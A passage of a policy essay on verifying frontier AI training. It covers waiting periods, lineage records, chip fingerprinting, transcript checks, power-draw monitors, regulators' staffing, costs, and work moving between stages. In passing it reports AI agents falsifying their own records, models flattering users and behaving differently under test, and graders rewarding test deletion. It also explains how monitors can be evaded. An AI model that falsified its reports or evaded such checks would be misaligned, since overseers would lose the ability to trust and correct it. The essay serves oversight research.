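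The wait may also be worthwhile because it gives people some time to find a new model's faults before the model writes data and code for the next one. Two weeks is enough to run many tests and read some unusual transcripts, but perhaps not to investigate what turns up. A 60-day wait would give outside evaluators time to do their own work and the company time to respond.

The exemption for safety work is a weak point for that purpose. Suppose Heron's safety team uses the new model during the 14 days to write examples of honest behaviour for training its successor. This is safety research, but it also lets the new model shape its successor's character before people have had time to study the new model. Requiring the team to confirm first that the model is safe for internal use helps, but a model that is safe to run in a sandbox can still write subtly bad training data. A rule could let safety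 teams use the model for tests and monitoring immediately, but hold back the training data it writes until the wait ends.

The boundary of the exemption is also hard to enforce. A tool that helps agents notice their own mistakes makes them both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what is exempt, and that Amodei's essay does not say whether anyone will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. Amodei does suggest that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. A lineage record would supply much of the evidence such an evaluator needs by showing when the new model first wrote data or code for its successor.

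Companies could also avoid the wait by improving their models in smaller steps. If a law covers only models that are much more capable than the previous one, a developer could train five modest updates, using each to help build the next. Regulators would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that they count all the changes in between.

Representative Greg Casar has gone further and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have put the ban into a bill. Under a ban, the length of the wait would not matter for the most dangerous systems, but a regulator would still have to tell which research was leading towards such a system.

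### Inputs that a reviewer can still check

People who prefer narrow scrutiny can accept that models make many inputs but argue that this changes little. A proof-checking program can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing whether a student or Egret wrote it, and engineers can test code in the same way. Chips, networking equipment and most shared software are also the same as before. On this view, reviewers should check a model's inputs and then the model, but not the earlier models that made those inputs.

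They can add that a team required to scrutinise everything would scrutinise nothing properly. If a review team could read every code change in 2024, and each engineer now produces eight times as much, the same team can read only one change in eight. If a rule made the team review every change, it would have an eighth of the time for each, and a change to the training objective would get as little attention as a new colour for a chart.

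This is a good argument against treating every use of AI as suspect. It also fits how developers work, since they already test code and check answers automatically. But it works better for single items than for large collections. Ten million maths solutions can all be correct while the choice of problems and methods reflects Egret's preferences, and checking each solution would not reveal those preferences.

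A proof checker would also miss a habit of praising the reader between steps. The developer can add a check for the habit once someone notices it. Until then, the best clue may be that Egret flatters people in ordinary conversation, which a reviewer would discover by testing Egret rather than reading proofs.

Making a model can be separated from making some of its inputs. A regulator reviewing Heron's behaviour can leave out chip designers, PyTorch's volunteers and people who write public web pages. The separation is much weaker when an earlier model does the grading, selects data or chooses experiments, because the input is then that model's judgement. Checking this work properly means examining the earlier model and how the developer used it.

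That need not require a huge inspection programme if the duty falls on frontier developers, which already hold most of the relevant records. Heron's developer might use automatic tests for routine code and have people examine the models that graded its RL runs. It would also have to explain which contributions it had left to the automatic tests and why, since a company in a hurry would be tempted to leave nearly everything to them.

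How well this works depends on how much people still direct the research. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, so a reviewer could ask them why nobody had tried a certain experiment. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If agents choose most of the experiments, the reviewer will have to rely more on the agents' own records, and some of the agents in the July attack falsified theirs.

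## What outsiders can verify at each stage, and at what cost

Records of who graded a model or chose its experiments help a regulator only if somebody outside the company can check them. The stage that matters most may therefore be a poor place for scrutiny. Suppose most of Heron's bad behavior comes from experiments that agents chose and recorded themselves. A rule about those experiments would target the right stage, but a company that broke it would be unlikely to be caught. Scrutiny at release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, but anyone with an account can test a released model.

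| Stage | What an outsider can observe | Who can observe it | What they would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | Chip sales, buildings, power use, customers' identities | Regulators, chip sellers, cloud providers | What the chips are computing | Record-keeping, site visits |
| Data, graders and tools | Datasets, filters, grading code | Auditors with confidential access | Undeclared inputs, a few hundred poisoned documents | Experts' time, exposure of secrets |
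| Pre-training | Compute, saved weights, prediction scores | Whomever the developer admits | What the model will be able to do | Re-running samples, delay after a bad review |
| RL and evaluation | Transcripts, scores, security alerts | Embedded evaluators | Altered records, undeclared runs | Extra compute for monitoring, delay |
| Internal deployment | Access logs, risk summaries, reports from staff | Embedded evaluators, employees | Models that nobody has mentioned | Staff time, exposure of secrets |
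| Release and use | The model's answers and actions | Customers, researchers, government testers | Earlier harm, behaviour with a hidden trigger | Testing, lost sales |
| The whole developer | Policies, spending, past incidents | Auditors, embedded evaluators | Faults that nobody inside has noticed | Permanent inspectors |

In the middle rows, outsiders see mostly what the developer chooses to show them. For example, the Greek technology site Infocom reports that third parties cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity scores because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code.

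### Fingerprints of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could check a large training run after it happened. Each chip in a training cluster holds part of the model's weights. Firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would pause it at random moments, copy those weights to the developer's storage and keep a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings and saved versions of the whole model.

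An inspector would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints of model weights stored on them, and ask for the transcript of the training that produced those weights. Re-running a few short stretches of the training would show whether the transcript leads to those weights.

The inspector needs to check only a few chips to find a large run. Suppose Heron's developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for five weeks, and each chip saves a fingerprint of its weights once every ten days on average. About 97 per cent of those 20,000 chips will hold at least one fingerprint from the run, so a chip chosen at random from all 100,000 has a 19 per cent chance of holding one. Inspecting 11 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding the run. If the run had used only 200 chips, the inspector would need to check nearly 1,200 for the same chance.

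Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips worldwide, and the number of inspections needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

If it worked, Shavit's scheme would let inspectors check how much compute a training run used, what data went into it and whether the resulting model broke an agreed limit. But it needs a reliable register of chips, firmware that a government hacker cannot fake, and a small cluster, trusted by both sides, where the inspector can re-run training without taking the developer's secrets. Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features. The chips used for training also run climate models, and Shavit had no straightforward way for firmware to tell the two kinds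 of work apart.

### Catching a false transcript

A dishonest developer could invent a transcript that leaves out the forbidden data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests to catch this. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. In one test, the verifier therefore checks whether each saved version of the model is best at predicting the data that the developer says came immediately before it.

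Another safeguard makes it hard for a developer to invent a harmless-looking dataset that fits the finished weights. The developer must calculate the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document changes both, so a false dataset would no longer match the saved versions of the model.

These tests caught several kinds of cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. In one case, the developer secretly switched from one training run to another. The weights jumped at the switch, and the model showed no memory of the earlier data. In another, the developer secretly added computer code to the training data for one stretch of the run, equal to 5 per cent of the declared data. The memory test missed this, but the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running the stretch exposed the difference.

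Checking 1 per cent of the data this way takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. For Heron that would be about 11 hours on its own cluster, plus the time needed to re-run any suspicious stretches. The largest model in the experiments had one billion parameters, a two-hundredth of Heron's size. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but a frontier run also uses more complicated software and hardware that the verifier would have to reproduce.

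The tests cannot detect small additions, so they would miss the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. They also do not apply to reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. A developer can commit to a dataset before pre-training but not before RL, because the model's own attempts become training material during the run.

### Six layers of evidence

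Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine technical checks with checks by people. Inspectors would have to confirm four things:

- Declared models and their outputs came about as the developer claims.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
- Declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres.
- Nobody is running a hidden data centre.

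Someone planning to cheat would choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a well-informed cheat would hide a data centre and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence for these tasks: security features in chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Having several layers helps because one can catch a violation that another misses. If three of them each had an even chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be seven in eight.

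Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they work poorly when only a few loyal people know about the violation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could bypass the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. They also limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors might be able to verify a rule that covers 90 per cent of Heron's training data, but not necessarily one that covers every document.

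None of these three papers reports a trial on a frontier model. Shavit's paper proposes a design with open problems, Choi and colleagues ran their tests on small models, and many of the devices in the RAND working paper do not exist yet.

### Listening to the power supply

The sensor layer has advanced most recently. During pre-training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in a whole data centre's power draw, using a meter that the operator does not control.

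In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings. An operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings by varying the amount of work in each step, but a day of observation still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small experiments, a model trained this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to learn as much. If that held for Heron, its five-week run would take roughly 10 to 18 weeks.

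These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, which may leave out complications found in a real one. The meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor on real measurements, though from a single chip. He recorded the chip's electric current while it did its declared work, then looked for later departures from that pattern. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

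At that rate, monitoring each of Heron's 20,000 chips separately would raise more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. A regulator would have to combine the signals and respond only when many chips changed together. That seems feasible for a large training run but less so for a small one.

The reference recording is easier to attack than the sensor. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether, without alerting the inspector. Someone must therefore ensure that the chip does only its declared work during the recording, which is the problem the sensor was supposed to solve.

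Even a perfect power meter could not identify the data, the graders or the purpose of a run.

### Inspectors and auditors

Outsiders can request this missing information if the law obliges the company to answer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel answers from developers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

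The European Commission says the AI Office spent a year holding technical discussions with developers about their compliance before it could enforce the rules. The first formal step came in late August, when the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The answers are the companies' own accounts, so officials would need to inspect the underlying records or test the models to find a careful omission.

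The European Commission's AI Office may not have enough people to do this often. It has 40 staff working on AI safety, little more than one for each company that received a request (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). By contrast, Kwon and Casper point out that inspectors at US nuclear plants work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

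The size of the fine matters less if detection is unlikely. Heron's developer, with revenue of $2 billion, could face a fine of about $60 million. With a one-in-three chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $20 million, half the chip cost of a six-week delay.

American proposals have the same staffing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI, in which CAISI would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, as under the American AI Security Act. The paper also warns that the framework's audits and tests for severe risk rely on methods that do not yet exist.

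In September, OpenAI offered to let outsiders assess its models during training, when they could see behaviour that a release test would miss. For Astra, OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. An assessor could compare the results with the monitoring records of the model's ordinary work. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result from testing only at the end is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

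Private auditors could supply some of the staff that governments lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses how third parties could rigorously assess safety and security practices at leading companies. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

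Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who may act as an auditor. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certification would help developers defend against some lawsuits. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it would not show that an auditor was competent. The legal protection in SB 813 would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

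### What the checks cost

Keeping records is cheap. If each saved version of Heron takes three terabytes and the developer saves one a day, the five-week run produces 105 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing all of it costs about $2,100 a month, which is less than the cost of running the cluster for four minutes at $2 per chip-hour.

Monitoring takes more compute. OpenAI's system, which has an estimated 20 per cent overhead, examines the model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security. The added compute differs between training and evaluation. Suppose Heron's RL run uses a tenth as much compute as its pre-training, and four fifths of that goes on the model's attempts at tasks. Monitoring those attempts would add about 13 hours on the cluster.

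Delay costs much more than the monitoring. A six-week wait would leave the cluster idle for about 75 times as long as the monitoring would occupy it, unless the developer used the chips for something else. Moving staff to safety work, as Anthropic has done, is also expensive. If 100 such employees each cost $500,000 a year, the total is $50 million a year, not counting the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

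Shavit argues that developers will accept a 1 per cent overhead on training compute much more readily than a 20 per cent one. This favours using low-overhead checks on every run and reserving more demanding ones for runs that look suspicious. It also favours setting the standard of evidence early, because a developer that learns only in the final week what an inspector wants may have to repeat months of work.

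Good cost estimates for smaller firms are scarce. A start-up that spends $2 million a year on inference would pay $400,000 for OpenAI's level of monitoring if the same percentage applied. It would also need someone to answer alerts within half an hour, day and night, which takes about five people however few models the company trains. Rules that apply only to very large developers spare smaller firms most of this burden but leave their models unchecked.

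### Work that moves to another stage

A company that faces a costly check at one stage has a reason to move work to another. This displacement can happen without any intention to deceive. If pre-training needs a permit and RL does not, a manager under pressure to improve the model will put more of the budget into RL.

Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari describes four ways to get a highly capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or spend more compute when the model answers. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The developer then pays more each time someone uses that model.

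The table gives a likely way round each check if it stands alone, and another check that would make the move less attractive.

| Where scrutiny falls | Where the work could go | What would limit the move |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud customers | The developer's own data centre, or several smaller sites | A chip register and independent power meters |
| Pre-training above a compute threshold | RL, or longer reasoning in use | Counting RL compute and testing the finished model |
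| The developer's own data and graders | A supplier, or an earlier model | Lineage records and access to suppliers |
| Release | Internal deployment | A review before internal use, and protection for staff who report concerns |
| Large companies | Small firms using downloaded weights | Tests before anyone publishes the weights |

Some combinations of checks work better than others because each check covers much of what the other misses. Power meters can reveal undeclared training but cannot identify the data, while an embedded evaluator can read the data but may never hear about an undeclared run. By contrast, a release test and a government licence at release both come too late for a model that stays inside the company.

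Two checks also limit displacement better if they share records. Suppose a safety case for Heron's RL run allows 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and forbids internet access. The evaluator who reviews Heron for internal use should receive the run's actual compute total and network logs. If the run used twice the allowed compute, or half the work moved to a supplier, the evaluator should be able to see that before employees start to rely on the model.

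Coordination within one country cannot prevent a company from moving work abroad. Conditions on chip exports would help where the exporting country can enforce them. They are less useful against a country that makes its own chips. In that case, governments would need an agreement and some of the verification tools that are still experimental.

### A trial of different combinations

A trial could show which combinations work before a legislature makes any of them compulsory. There are too few frontier developers to assign whole companies to different rules and compare the results. Researchers could instead plant known violations in realistic but contained projects and ask separate teams of inspectors to find them.

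A trial could plant violations and compare how well three groups of inspectors find them. The first group might test only the finished model. The second might also review it before internal use, and the third would have training transcripts, a lineage record and power readings as well. The violations could include an undeclared RL run, a grader that rewards deleting tests, a hidden backdoor and an unreported internal model. The people planting them should know the rules and have a budget for evasion. Otherwise, a check that catches only careless people would look better in the trial than in practice.

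The researchers would count how many violations each group found and whether it found them before the model could have done harm. They would also record false alarms, inspectors' hours, extra compute, days of delay and any leaked secrets. To measure displacement, they would track how much computing and staff time moved between stages after the developers learned which checks they faced. A combination that caught 80 per cent of violations at its chosen stage might still fail if most of the risky work had moved to other stages.

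With 40 planted violations per group, the trial could reliably distinguish a combination that catches half from one that catches 80 per cent. Distinguishing 70 per cent from 80 would take roughly 300 per group. Researchers could build that many faulty graders fairly cheaply, but not that many frontier training runs, so the evidence would probably be strongest for the smaller stages and weakest for pre-training.
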